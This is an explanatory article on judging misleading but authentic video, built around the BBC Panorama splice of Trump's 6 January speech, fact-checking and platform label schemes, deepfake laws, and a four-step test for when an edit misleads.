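# How AI systems should judge authentic footage that is edited or stripped of context to mislead

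## What misleading authentic footage is and where AI systems judge it

Misleading authentic footage is video, audio or photography of a real event that contains nothing synthetic but leaves people believing something false about the event. It misleads because of what someone did after it was recorded, such as cutting a sentence, swapping two remarks, joining shots from different hours, or posting an old clip under a new caption. Broadcasters, political campaigns and social media users produce such clips, sometimes by accident. AI systems now judge them when users ask a chatbot about a video, when platforms screen posts, and when a post needs a note explaining what a clip leaves out.

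Twelve seconds of a British television documentary raise most of the difficulties, and the dispute over them has left an unusually full paper trail.

### The Panorama edit

On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, an hour-long episode of its current affairs programme *Panorama*. About three minutes covered 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, and included a short excerpt from the speech he gave outside the White House before the attack. Viewers heard Trump say "we're going to walk down to the Capitol" and "I'll be there with you", followed without an apparent break by "we fight like hell" and a warning that otherwise "you're not going to have a country anymore".

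Trump spoke all of those words, but not in that sequence. Trump's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), which opened his lawsuit against the BBC, gives the position of each passage in his speech, which lasted 70 minutes and 53 seconds.

| Time into the speech | What Trump said | What the broadcast did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:52 | "we're going to walk down and I'll be there with you", and shortly afterwards "we're going to walk down to the Capitol", there to "cheer on our brave senators" | Kept the promise to be there and the mention of the Capitol, in reverse order; dropped the cheering |
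| 15:48 | The crowd would soon march to the Capitol "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard" | Left it out |
| 69:30 | Something was "really wrong"; "we fight like hell"; without that, "you're not going to have a country anymore" | Kept the lines about fighting and joined them to the walk |

The passages that the programme joined begin 54 minutes and 38 seconds apart. The BBC's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) lists three separate clips in the 12 seconds, so the sequence has two joins, and only the second is misleading. The first puts "walk down to the Capitol" before "I'll be there with you", which reverses two phrases from a single passage but tells viewers nothing false, because Trump did say he would walk there with the crowd. The second puts "we fight like hell" straight after that promise, which makes the fighting sound like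 part of the plan for the walk. In the speech, the fighting line came almost an hour after the talk of walking and followed a remark that something was wrong.

Even people who write about the case with the transcript in front of them get the order wrong. *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC* (Turley, 2026), a law professor's attack on the BBC's editing, placed the "peacefully" passage less than a minute after "fight like hell". According to the times in the complaint, it came almost 54 minutes before. The error matters because an appeal for peace straight after the fighting line would soften that line far more than one the crowd had heard most of an hour earlier.

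### The memo, the apology and the lawsuit

The edit drew little notice when it aired. The BBC's editorial standards committee discussed it in January and May 2025, and some members were uneasy. BBC News explained that the edit was meant to convey the message of the speech so that viewers could understand how Trump's supporters had received it, according to a letter that the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, later sent to a parliamentary committee. The standards committee did not take the matter further at the time.

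In a memo leaked to the press in early November 2025, Michael Prescott, a former external adviser to the standards committee, wrote that the splice had "materially misled" viewers. More than 500 complaints followed.

The New World's *Michael Prescott himself doctored Trump quote in his anti-BBC report* compared the quotation in Prescott's memo with the speech and showed that he, too, had cut it. He ran the promise to walk to the Capitol straight into the sentence about marching "peacefully and patriotically", with no ellipsis. In between, Trump had told the crowd that they would probably not be cheering so much for some of the legislators, and that "you'll never take back our country with weakness". The article is a polemic in the BBC's defence, but the times in Trump's own complaint confirm the gap, with the two passages beginning 56 seconds apart. Prescott's cut is far smaller than the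 BBC's and has the opposite effect, making the speech sound milder than it was.

Tim Davie, the BBC's director general, and Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, resigned on 9 November 2025. The next day Shah apologised to Parliament for an "error of judgement". On 13 November the BBC published a retraction, reproduced by Press Gazette, which accepted that the edit had "unintentionally created the impression" of one continuous stretch of speech and so gave the mistaken impression of "a direct call for violent action". Shah also wrote to the White House to apologise, but Michigan Public's *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech* (2025) reported that the BBC refused to pay compensation and denied that Trump had a case for defamation. *BBC apologizes to Trump over documentary edit* (Sexton, 2025) lists the BBC's reasons: it had not shown the programme on its US channels, it had cut the speech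 to shorten it and meant no malice, Trump had won the election anyway, and the clip was part of an hour-long programme that gave Trump's supporters plenty of airtime.

Trump sued for $10 billion in a federal court in Florida that December, claiming defamation and a violation of a Florida law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz let the defamation claim go forward but dismissed the trade-practices claim because the documentary was not commercial speech, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026).

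A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. At this stage Kuntz found only that Trump had plausibly alleged actual malice. Kuntz relied partly on a similar edit of the same speech in a 2022 episode of *Newsnight*, another BBC programme, though Trump had not alleged that the same people made both edits. The ruling did not decide whether Trump had proved anything, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump defamation lawsuit against BBC may continue, judge rules*, and Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026).

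The BBC then asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta for an extraordinary order to undo the ruling. A three-judge panel refused on 1 December 2026 without a written opinion, as Larson (2026) reported in *BBC Loses Long-Shot Appeal to Throw Out Trump Defamation Lawsuit*, so the case continues. A court has ordered Trump to give sworn testimony by 11 December, though Associated Press noted that the date could still move.

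### Real, edited, misleading

Much of the public dispute over the clip has confused three questions: whether the footage is real, whether someone edited it, and whether it misleads. The White House calls the video "doctored" and "bogus", and Trump's complaint calls it a "fabricated" depiction. Someone who knew only those words could reasonably think the BBC had faked the pictures or the voice, which it did not. The BBC does not deny splicing Trump's words, but it pointed out in its motion that he does not contest having spoken them.

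The footage is real and the BBC edited it, but neither fact settles whether the clip misleads. Television almost never runs a 70-minute speech whole, and a news bulletin that trims one to a single complete sentence has edited it too, just as *Panorama* did. Most such trims are benign edits, meaning they shorten the footage without leading viewers to a false conclusion. An objection to the BBC's clip based only on the cutting would also apply to most of the evening news.

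To decide whether a clip misleads, a judge has to compare its implied claim with the full record. The implied claim is what an ordinary viewer would conclude from the clip, though nobody states it. The full record is the longest available recording of the event, with its date, place and source. An ordinary viewer of *Panorama* would have concluded that Trump told a crowd, in one continuous statement, to march on the Capitol and fight. The full record shows that this did not happen, and the BBC now accepts this.

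Some people still defend the edit, and their argument is worth considering because AI systems will meet it often. The New World holds that the BBC's cut at least conveyed the overall impression of the march accurately, and BBC News told the standards committee something similar. Both defences replace the edit's implied claim that Trump said these things together with a claim about what the speech meant to the people who heard it and how it affected them. A transcript with times can settle the first claim, but people who know the transcript well disagree about the second. An AI system that does not specify which claim it is judging can reach either answer.

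Intent and harm are also separate from whether footage misleads. The BBC's word "unintentionally" bears on blame, and a court weighing actual malice has to consider intent, but viewers form the same false belief either way. Prescott told members of Parliament that the edit had "probably not" tarnished Trump's reputation, as Roberts reported in *Donald Trump's reputation 'probably' not tarnished by Panorama edit, UK MPs told*. That is consistent with Prescott's earlier written claim that the edit materially misled viewers.

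### The kinds of misleading clip

The splice in *Panorama* is a selective edit: a cut, reordering or splice of authentic footage that changes what it seems to show.

The same programme also contained decontextualised footage, which is unaltered footage presented with a wrong or missing time, place, speaker or surrounding event. Straight after the speech, viewers saw marchers heading for the Capitol. Prescott objected in a memo that this footage was filmed before Trump began to speak, according to The Coventry Observer's *Whistleblower Claims BBC Misled Viewers With Edited Trump Footage*. Its position in the programme was enough to suggest that the crowd was responding to the speech. Checking the shot itself for cuts would not reveal the problem.

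Researchers have used the term "cheap fake" since 2019 for media made misleading with simple tools or a false context. It covers selective edits and footage taken out of context, as well as cruder tricks such as slowing a recording until a sober speaker sounds drunk. The term became a partisan issue in the United States in 2024. Another drawback is that "fake" suggests invented images, which most cheap fakes don't contain.

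A deepfake is media generated or altered with AI to seem like a real recording. Full Fact's *Another AI-generated video of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer circulates online* describes one. The British fact-checking organisation traced the opening shot to genuine footage of Trump talking to reporters about something else. The mouth movements did not match the sound, and Full Fact strongly suspected that the voice came from an AI text-to-voice tool. A deepfake can therefore include real pictures, but the synthetic voice laid over them means this clip is not authentic footage.

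A detector built to find synthetic media checks only whether footage is real. A perfect detector would correctly report that the *Panorama* clip contains no AI-generated content, but a user who took that to mean nothing was wrong with the clip would be misled again.

### Who judges such clips

People did this work before AI systems did, and still do. Professional fact-checkers trace a clip or claim to its origin, compare the two and publish what they found, usually with a rating from their own scale. On Community Notes, users write notes on posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

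AI systems judge the same clips in three roles. The system is often a vision-language model, which takes text along with images or video frames and answers in text. The system's ruling is a label, a context note, an answer or a refusal to decide.

A chatbot gets the clip from a user who wants to know whether it is true. A natural question about the *Panorama* clip is "did he really say this?", but a simple yes or no would mislead. "Yes" would endorse the false sequence along with the real phrases, and "no" could suggest that the BBC invented the words. A useful answer has to say that Trump spoke each phrase but that nearly 55 minutes separate the line about walking from the line about fighting. If the chatbot can search the web, it will also find pages that call the video bogus, pages that call the edit fair, and at least one that misplaces the "peacefully" passage. The user can at least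 challenge the answer and ask where it came from.

In moderation, a classifier goes through posts in bulk and flags some of them, and the platform decides whether to send a flagged post to a human reviewer, limit its spread or attach a warning. Nobody has asked a question, so the system has to infer the claim from the clip and its caption, and at that volume it may have little chance to look for the original recording. The two simplest rules both fail, because flagging every clip with a cut in it catches ordinary news reports, while passing everything that shows no sign of AI generation lets through the *Panorama* edit. The person who posted the clip may see only the penalty and not the reasoning.

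In the third job, the system drafts a context note, a sentence or two beneath a post, which people may then rate, correct or reject. The draft has to supply the missing fact and cite a source readers can check. For the *Panorama* clip, the system might write that the video joins remarks made about 55 minutes apart and leaves out a call to march peacefully. Even a note this short requires choosing what to leave out of a 70-minute speech. A draft correcting the BBC's edit would repeat Prescott's if it quoted the promise to walk to the Capitol and then the words "peacefully and patriotically" without showing the gap between them.

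## How fact-checkers, platforms and laws classify edited footage

Most of the terms for what is wrong with a misleading clip come from classification schemes that journalists, platforms and lawmakers wrote for their own purposes. The schemes share many terms but define them differently, so the same clip can count as altered under one and as only missing context under another, and some clearly misleading clips get no label.

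### The Washington Post guide and the cheap fake

In 2019 The Washington Post's fact-checking team published *The Fact Checker's Guide to Manipulated Video*, which sorts misleading videos into six types under three branches. VideoNuze, a trade publication, listed the types when the guide launched. Glenn Kessler, the team's editor, named the branches in a First Draft interview, *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video*.

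| Branch | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Misrepresentation | Unaltered video that someone presents inaccurately |
| Missing context | Isolation | A brief clip from a longer video that creates a false narrative |
| Deceptive editing | Omission | Video with large portions cut out, presented as complete |
| Deceptive editing | Splicing | Separate videos edited together so that the story changes |
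| Malicious transformation | Doctoring | Deceptive changes to the frames or sound, such as a new speed, dubbed audio or added objects |
| Malicious transformation | Fabrication | Images or sound made with AI, including deepfakes |

Kessler's team spent five or six months on the guide and drew nearly all its examples from videos it had already fact-checked. The team did not test the labels on audiences, though the newspaper's copy desk reviewed the wording. Kessler hoped that other newsrooms, and companies such as Google and Facebook, would adopt the same terms.

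The guide has no category for benign edits, because all its types for authentic footage involve misleading people or changing the story. Isolation and omission are hard to tell apart. Someone who posts ten seconds of an hour-long speech has shared a brief clip from a longer video, which is isolation, but has also left out large portions of it, as in omission. Omission also requires the poster to present the remainder as a complete narrative, so the classification depends on whether viewers think they have seen everything, which may be easier to judge from the caption than from the cut.

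In February 2020, The Washington Post applied one of its own terms, "deceptive editing", to a video from Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign and gave it four "Pinocchios", its worst rating, as Poynter (2020) reported. The same article described a video edited to show Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, tearing up Donald Trump's State of the Union address at key moments in the speech. She tore up her copy only at the end.

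Also in 2019, Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* coined the term "cheap fake" and sorted manipulated media by how it is made. The paper reserves "deepfake" for video altered with machine learning to combine or generate human bodies and faces. Its cheap fakes include Photoshop work and lookalikes as well as slowed or relabelled footage.

Britt Paris and Joan Donovan use the terms "deepfake" and "cheap fake" to argue that deceptive media never depended on advanced technology. The terms suit that historical argument well but are much less useful for ruling on a particular clip. A slowed speech and an old protest video with a new caption are both cheap fakes, but they need different corrections. Viewers need to hear the speech at its real speed, and to know where and when the protest took place. The category also extends beyond authentic footage to fabrications such as a photo with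 a person added in Photoshop.

### MediaReview

MediaReview is a set of tags that fact-checkers attach to their articles so that search engines and social media platforms can read the findings automatically. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, led its development. Two Washington Post journalists, Phoebe Connelly and Nadine Ajaka, presented their idea for a taxonomy at a Duke meeting in March 2019. The resulting guide heavily inspired the first MediaReview proposal, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *What is MediaReview?* (2020).

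The tags include six codes for the state of a video, image or recording. Three of them correspond roughly to the guide's three branches:

- *DecontextualizedContent*, or "missing context", covers unaltered video that someone presents inaccurately. Examples are a wrong date or place, an altered transcript, or a brief clip from a longer video shared to mislead viewers.
- *EditedOrCroppedContent* covers video that someone has edited or rearranged, including by joining several videos or cutting out large portions.
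- *TransformedContent* covers changes to the footage itself, such as a different speed, dubbed audio or added objects. Deepfakes are a subset.

The fourth code, *OriginalMediaContent*, means that a fact-checker found no sign of misleading alteration, though the video may still contain false claims. The last two are for staged content and for satire or parody.

Merging the guide's types puts doctoring and fabrication under one code, so a real speech played slowly gets the same tag as a deepfake. Isolation and omission are still hard to tell apart, and they now fall under separate codes. The most workable reading puts one unbroken stretch of a longer video under missing context and a video with internal cuts under edited content, but the definitions don't make this fully explicit.

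The definition of edited video also begins with any video that "has been edited or rearranged". Read literally, this includes benign edits, whereas the matching definition for images requires that the edit mislead people. Fact-checkers rarely write articles about ordinary news edits, so the broad wording may cause them little trouble, but a developer who trains a classifier on their tags will have few examples of benign edits.

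According to *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, which defines the codes, each code applies to a piece of media as it was published or shared in a particular context. The same unedited video of a protest in Serbia would be "original" in a post that gives the correct location, and both "original" and "missing context" in a post that gives the location as the Netherlands. Codes can overlap unless they contradict each other, as "original" and "edited" would.

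Fact-checkers at 43 outlets in 22 countries had made 1,156 MediaReview entries by February 2022. Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022) found that 56% were rated "missing context" and 20% "original". Many of the videos rated "original" showed people making false claims to a camera. When the lab began this work in 2019, it had expected deepfakes to be the most imminent threat.

These figures cover what fact-checkers chose to check, and 78% of the checked items came from Facebook and Instagram, whose owner paid for much of the checking. They also predate today's AI video generators, so the share of synthetic video is probably higher now. The tags never became universal. In Google's index for May 2026, they appeared on fewer than 1,000 web domains.

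### Meta's ratings

Meta pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram, though no longer in the United States. The ratings are False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. Meta added Altered and Missing Context in August 2020. Summer Chen of the Taiwan FactCheck Center told Poynter (2020) that before then it was hard to say whether the false part of a post was the image or the caption.

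Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, last updated in May 2024, puts authentic footage under three different ratings, depending on what someone did with it.

Meta's **False** rating covers content with no basis in fact, such as invented quotes, and authentic media offered as proof of an unrelated event. One example is a real photograph of an undamaged town, taken before an incident but posted as evidence that the incident did no damage. Under MediaReview, the same photograph would be classified as missing context.

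The **Altered** rating covers media that someone has edited or synthesised, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that could mislead people about something with no basis in fact. It includes splices but not excerpts. It also includes edits that omit or reorder a person's words "to reverse the meaning of the statement", such as cutting the "not" from "I will not do X".

**Missing Context** applies to content that implies a false claim without stating it. It covers an unaltered excerpt that distorts the meaning of the original. Meta's example is a clip of a group chanting that its protest is peaceful, when the fuller video shows the same people instigating violence. It also covers pairing "authentic text excerpts" from a speech so that the meaning changes without being reversed. It excludes clips of authentic speech by politicians.

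It is easy to tell whether an edit changes a statement or reverses it when the edit removes a "not", but most disputed edits are less clear. When Facebook introduced its Missing Context rating in 2020, for example, it described a clip in which an editor had turned a political official's "I would support this initiative if …" into "I support this initiative".

That clip doesn't clearly fit any of the current definitions. The editor cut "would" from the middle of the sentence as well as dropping the condition, so the result is more than an excerpt. If the official thought the condition would never be met, the edit turned a refusal into an endorsement, and Altered fits. If the official only wanted a few changes first, the edit overstated the official's support but didn't reverse their position. Missing Context would then be the natural rating, as it was in 2020, but a fact-checker would have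 to check whether the exclusion for politicians now rules it out.

Rappler, a Philippine news site that rates posts for Meta, reported another of the company's launch examples, a post claiming that a government programme's funding had been "zeroed out" when the government had only reduced it. That post states its false claim outright, whereas the current definition covers claims that content only implies. Ratings from 2020 and 2026 may therefore mean different things even when they have the same name.

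Facebook exempted politicians from fact-checking on the grounds that people should hear directly what politicians say, according to Poynter's *Facebook defines ‘politician,’ but will it solve the problem?*. This reasoning makes sense for a speech that a politician posts, but much less for a clip of the same politician that an opponent has edited, because viewers don't hear directly what the politician said.

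During the 2019 British general election, the Conservative Party edited footage of Keir Starmer, then an opposition Labour politician, to make it look as though he could not answer a question about Brexit. Full Fact, which was rating posts for Facebook, could not rate the party's own post. It rated copies that ordinary users had shared, but Facebook told it to remove those ratings (Tobitt, 2020, *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video*). Full Fact objected that the video was not "direct and unedited speech", which the guidelines protected at the time.

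Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* still broadly excludes "speech from politicians" from fact-checking, but does not make clear whether a misleadingly edited clip of that speech still counts as the politician's.

### Two Oversight Board cases

Meta also has rules for manipulated media that do not depend on a fact-checker's rating. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts Meta must follow, has twice considered how those rules apply to real footage.

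The first case, from February 2024, concerned a seven-second video of President Joe Biden. In the original footage, from October 2022, Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and a caption called him a "sick pedophile".

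Meta's policy at the time covered only video that was altered with AI and made people appear to say words they had not said. The Oversight Board agreed that the post could stay up because the looped video met neither condition. The Board also thought the loop was so obvious that an average user would not mistake the video for unaltered footage.

According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden*, a minority disagreed and wanted Meta to remove the video because they thought it could still mislead an average user. The minority had a point, because viewers who notice an edit can still be misled. Someone can see that the footage repeats and still believe that Biden touched his granddaughter in that way.

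The whole Oversight Board criticised the policy for focusing on how people make a video rather than on the harm it could do. Co-chair Michael McConnell said in the Board's press release that the policy "makes little sense". The Board asked Meta to cover altered audio and video however people had made it, including videos that show people doing things they did not do. It also wanted Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. The label would go on the video itself, wherever anyone posted it.

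Such a label would work for the Biden loop, which misrepresents the same moment in every post, but not for decontextualised footage, which may be accurate in one post and misleading in another. MediaReview allows for this by tying each code to a particular context.

In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed Meta's promise to carry out all three recommendations. Meta later used three labels for manipulated media. Two, "AI Info" and "High-Risk AI", are for content made or altered with AI. Only the third, "High-Risk", covers edits made by other means. It applies only when the content is especially likely to seriously deceive people about an important public issue and there are reliable signs that someone digitally created or altered it.

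The Board considered that label in November 2025, in a case from the Philippines about an eight-second video. A Facebook user had reshared the video after former President Rodrigo Duterte was arrested that March and taken to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. The footage showed a street protest in Serbia, with Serbian flags visible, but someone had added chants of "Duterte!", a patriotic Tagalog song and the word "Netherland" as on-screen text.

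Three Philippine fact-checking organisations had rated similar videos False, but nobody rated this one. Meta automatically extends a rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and it decided that this post was too different, partly because the rated videos did not have the song. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* called the differences minor and the false claim the same. It accepted that automated matching might not be able to extend ratings to such posts at scale, since a copy with new audio could be an attempt to debunk the video.

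The Board agreed that Meta should leave the post up but found that Meta should have given it the High-Risk label. It counted the crowd footage as photorealistic video, and the added audio and text as a digital alteration. It saw a high risk of deception because the arrest was a major political issue and similar videos were spreading widely.

Meta did not apply the label because nobody had escalated the post to its internal teams, and by the time the Board took up the case the post was more than two months old and not spreading. Meta also argued that the post appeared two months before the May midterm elections, which left enough time for others to correct it. The Board replied that the arrest was itself a critical event and that Meta's public policy contained none of these limits.

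In a February 2026 update to its *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta declined to change its public wording. It said that a critical event is not the only factor it considers, and promised more detailed internal guidance on what counts as a matter of public importance. Users and outside researchers will therefore still have trouble predicting when the label applies.

The High-Risk label also depends on whether the video was digitally altered, which matters little to viewers. If the poster had left the video untouched and written "Netherlands" in the caption, people could have formed the same false belief about where the protest took place, but the label would not apply. Even when it does apply, people who try to reshare the post learn only that it may have been digitally created or altered, not that the crowd was in Serbia.

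### Deepfake laws

Laws on deepfakes mostly do not cover plain cuts, and they cover false captions even less. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires people and organisations that use an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Act's definition covers "AI-generated or manipulated" images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty falls on users of generative AI, so someone who cuts a speech with ordinary editing software has nothing to disclose under it, even though the definition includes "manipulated" footage.

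Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form. Systems released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing or leave the input and its meaning largely unchanged. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises them as covering manipulation that goes beyond "standard editing".

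An AI tool that chooses which parts of a speech to join is a harder case. Cutting and joining are standard editing, but the result can change what a speaker seems to have said. A lawyer could argue that such a splice falls outside the exception because it alters the meaning of the input, even though every word is real. Intent would not decide the question, because, according to Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines treated intent to deceive as irrelevant to whether something is a deep fake.

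Thirty-one US states had laws on political deepfakes by July 2026, although courts had blocked some of them, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Tech Policy Press compared state bills and found five main terms for what they regulate, including "synthetic media", "deepfakes" and "materially deceptive media". The bills also differ in the tools and methods they cover, which determines whether they can apply to an ordinary edit.

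*Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026), a Utah proposal from August 2026, takes the narrow approach. It would ban certain political media "produced by artificial intelligence" in the 45 days before an election. The ban would not cover a splice made by hand, however badly it misled voters.

Other drafts are broader. Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, which the advocacy group wrote for states to copy, covers recordings intentionally manipulated with AI techniques "or other digital technology" to create something realistic but false. A Vermont bill has similar wording and passed in February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections*. Ordinary editing software is digital technology, so a splice could qualify.

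The model law applies to media that seems to show a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. A court could find that the *Panorama* edit qualifies because it shows Trump making a statement he never made, or that it doesn't because it shows him saying only words he did say. The law also requires intent to injure a candidate or deceive voters. Untouched footage with a false caption almost certainly falls outside the law, because nobody has created or manipulated a recording.

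Courts may block some of these laws. California's AB 2839 prohibited knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content, but a federal court blocked it in October 2024 for violating the First Amendment, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. A law that also covered ordinary edits would restrict more political speech and could face stronger objections.

### Three clips under each scheme

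The table below applies these definitions to the *Panorama* splice, the Serbian protest video and an invented example of a trimmed clip, in which a government minister says "I support this scheme if the council can pay for it" and someone posts only the first four words as one unbroken clip. The entries for Meta's rules apply if an ordinary user posted each clip in a country where Meta still works with fact-checkers.

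| Scheme | *Panorama* splice | Trimmed clip of a minister | Serbian protest video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post guide | Omission or splicing | Isolation | Doctoring, for the added chants |
| Paris and Donovan | Cheap fake | Cheap fake | Cheap fake |
| MediaReview | Edited | Missing context, perhaps also original | Transformed, perhaps also missing context |
| Meta's fact-check ratings | Probably Altered | None; Missing Context if the speaker were not a politician | False, as fact-checkers rated similar videos |
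| Meta's High-Risk label | Possible | Unlikely | Required, according to the Oversight Board; Meta did not apply it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose, unless someone made the chants with AI |
| Public Citizen's model law | Arguable | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, since it shows a crowd and not a candidate |
| Balderree's Utah proposal | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

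Meta's rating for the *Panorama* splice is less certain than the table shows. Altered, one of Meta's most serious ratings, includes splices. The edit left out a call to march peacefully and gave the impression of a call for violence, so a fact-checker could reasonably say that it reversed Trump's meaning. Another might decide that it sharpened his meaning without reversing it. That would point towards Missing Context, where the exclusion for politicians could leave the clip with no rating.

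The facts of the Serbian video are easier to establish, because nobody who has seen the evidence disputes where the protest took place. Its labels still vary, though each is correct by its own definition, because some schemes prioritize the added sound and others the false location. Meta's fact-checkers rated similar videos False because the footage came from an unrelated event. The Board treated the post as digitally altered, and a fact-checker using MediaReview would probably call it transformed.

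A classifier trained on one scheme's labels will therefore seem wrong by another's, even when it has analyzed the clip correctly. Suppose a developer trains a model on Meta's ratings and tests it on MediaReview tags. The model gives the minister's trimmed clip no label, as Meta's rules require, but this counts as a miss on the test. It labels an old photograph with a false date "False", but the test's answer is "missing context". The model's score would partly reflect differences between the two schemes.

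Combining the two sets of labels would make matters worse, because both include a category named "missing context" but define it differently. Nearly identical posts would have contradictory answers, so the model could not learn a consistent rule from them. The exclusion for politicians is especially hard to learn from footage alone, since the same cut gets a different answer depending on the speaker's job.

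Posts without a rating are also unreliable examples of harmless content. The Duterte post had no rating because fact-checkers never reviewed it, and the copies of the Starmer video lost their ratings because Facebook intervened. A developer who treated every unrated post as benign would train the model to approve both.

Developers could avoid much of this problem by recording the facts that the labels depend on: where the cuts fall, whether anyone added sound, where and when the event took place, what the post claims about it and who is speaking. They could then work out most of each scheme's labels by rule, and update them when a platform changes its definitions. But a list of cuts doesn't show whether an edit has changed or reversed a speaker's meaning, so someone still has to judge that.

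## Deciding when an edit misleads

All editing leaves something out, and a fair 12-second excerpt from Trump's speech would have dropped as much of it as *Panorama* did. An omission misleads when viewers rely on the missing part not existing. When an editor cuts "if the council can pay for it" from the minister's sentence, viewers believe that the minister set no conditions, because they expect an honest editor to have kept one. Cutting a cough doesn't mislead them, because they don't take its absence to mean that the speaker didn't cough.

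### How true footage conveys a false claim

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) how people communicate things they never state. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, since a teacher with anything better to report would have reported it. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature. Implicatures work because listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving enough information, staying relevant and telling events in order.

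Viewers trust editors in the same way. They assume that a clip contains the part of the speech that matters, and that two remarks played back to back belong together. The *Panorama* splice depended mostly on the second assumption. Viewers who heard "I'll be there with you" followed by "we fight like hell" had no reason to think that Trump had changed the subject in between.

Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), asks whether misleading people in this way is better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a man who hopes to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy cooks her meal with peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says no. His careful wording doesn't excuse him, and Saul concludes that misleading is not in general morally better than lying. Similarly, if an edited video leaves viewers with the same false belief that a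 fabricated one would, the fact that every word is genuine is no reason to judge it more mildly.

Emanuel Viebahn argues in *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) that people can lie with pictures. Many philosophers hold that a liar has to say something, which would rule this out. In August 1997 a British newspaper, The Mirror, printed a photograph altered so that Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing another way. Viebahn counts the altered picture as a lie because it committed the newspaper to the claim that the two were facing each other, and the newspaper could not plausibly deny having made that claim. An unaltered photograph of two people facing each other could also mislead if someone used it to suggest that they were talking, but the publisher could reply that it had never claimed they spoke.

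Whoever trimmed the minister's sentence can give the same reply, because the minister did say those words. The BBC made a version of this argument in court, describing its cut as "ordinary editing" to condense a long speech. Inquisitr reported that Judge Kuntz rejected that description and wrote that the edit was "not trimming around the edges". An unmarked join inside what sounds like a single sentence is closer to The Mirror's altered photograph than to the unaltered one. Deniability is a good predictor of which clips people will argue about, but it is little help in judging how many viewers came away with a false belief.

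### A test in four steps

A judge, human or machine, can turn these ideas into a test.

1. Write down the implied claim, as a sentence specific enough to be false.
2. Check it against the full record.
3. Restore the smallest missing piece, and ask whether an ordinary viewer would still reach the same conclusion.
4. Ask whether the difference matters to the point at issue, meaning whatever the person who published the clip is using it to show.

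Writing the claim down first makes it harder to change the claim later to fit the ruling. The judge has to consider the caption along with the footage and check each claim the clip implies. If nobody can find the full record, the judge can't complete the second step and should say so.

The missing piece has to be the smallest one that changes the impression a clip leaves. Enough extra material will do that to any clip, so judges could otherwise add whatever context suits them. The piece is usually a few words or the length of a gap for a selective edit, and a date or a place for decontextualised footage.

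Restoring the missing context also separates the editor's faults from the speaker's. Suppose a politician gives a false unemployment figure in a fairly cut clip. Viewers may believe the figure, but unless the politician corrected it later in the speech, the full recording could mislead them too, so the fault is the politician's rather than the editor's.

The *Panorama* splice implies that Trump told the crowd in one statement to walk to the Capitol and fight. That claim fails the second step, although the two subjects were less separate in the speech than the 55-minute gap between the clips suggests. Simon Carne set out both passages in a post for Inforrm, a British media law blog, and they show that Trump mentioned the walk again a few sentences after the line about fighting. He said the crowd would go down Pennsylvania Avenue to the Capitol and try to give the weaker Republicans the "pride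 and boldness" they needed to "take back our country". A judge who worded the claim loosely, as "Trump spoke of fighting and of walking to the Capitol", would therefore find it true. The specific claim is false because Trump did not tell the crowd in either passage to fight when they got there.

The smallest useful fix is to tell viewers how long the gap was. They might still find the line about fighting inflammatory, but they would have much less reason to hear it as an instruction for the walk. According to evidence to members of Parliament that Carne quotes, BBC News thought the edit was justified but should have been more transparent, with some broadcast equivalent of an ellipsis. That smaller fix would show viewers that something was missing, but it probably wouldn't correct their conclusion, because many would still assume that the BBC had joined two parts of one instruction.

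The last step is easy here because the documentary used the excerpt to show Trump's part in the attack, and whether he told the crowd to fight is central to that.

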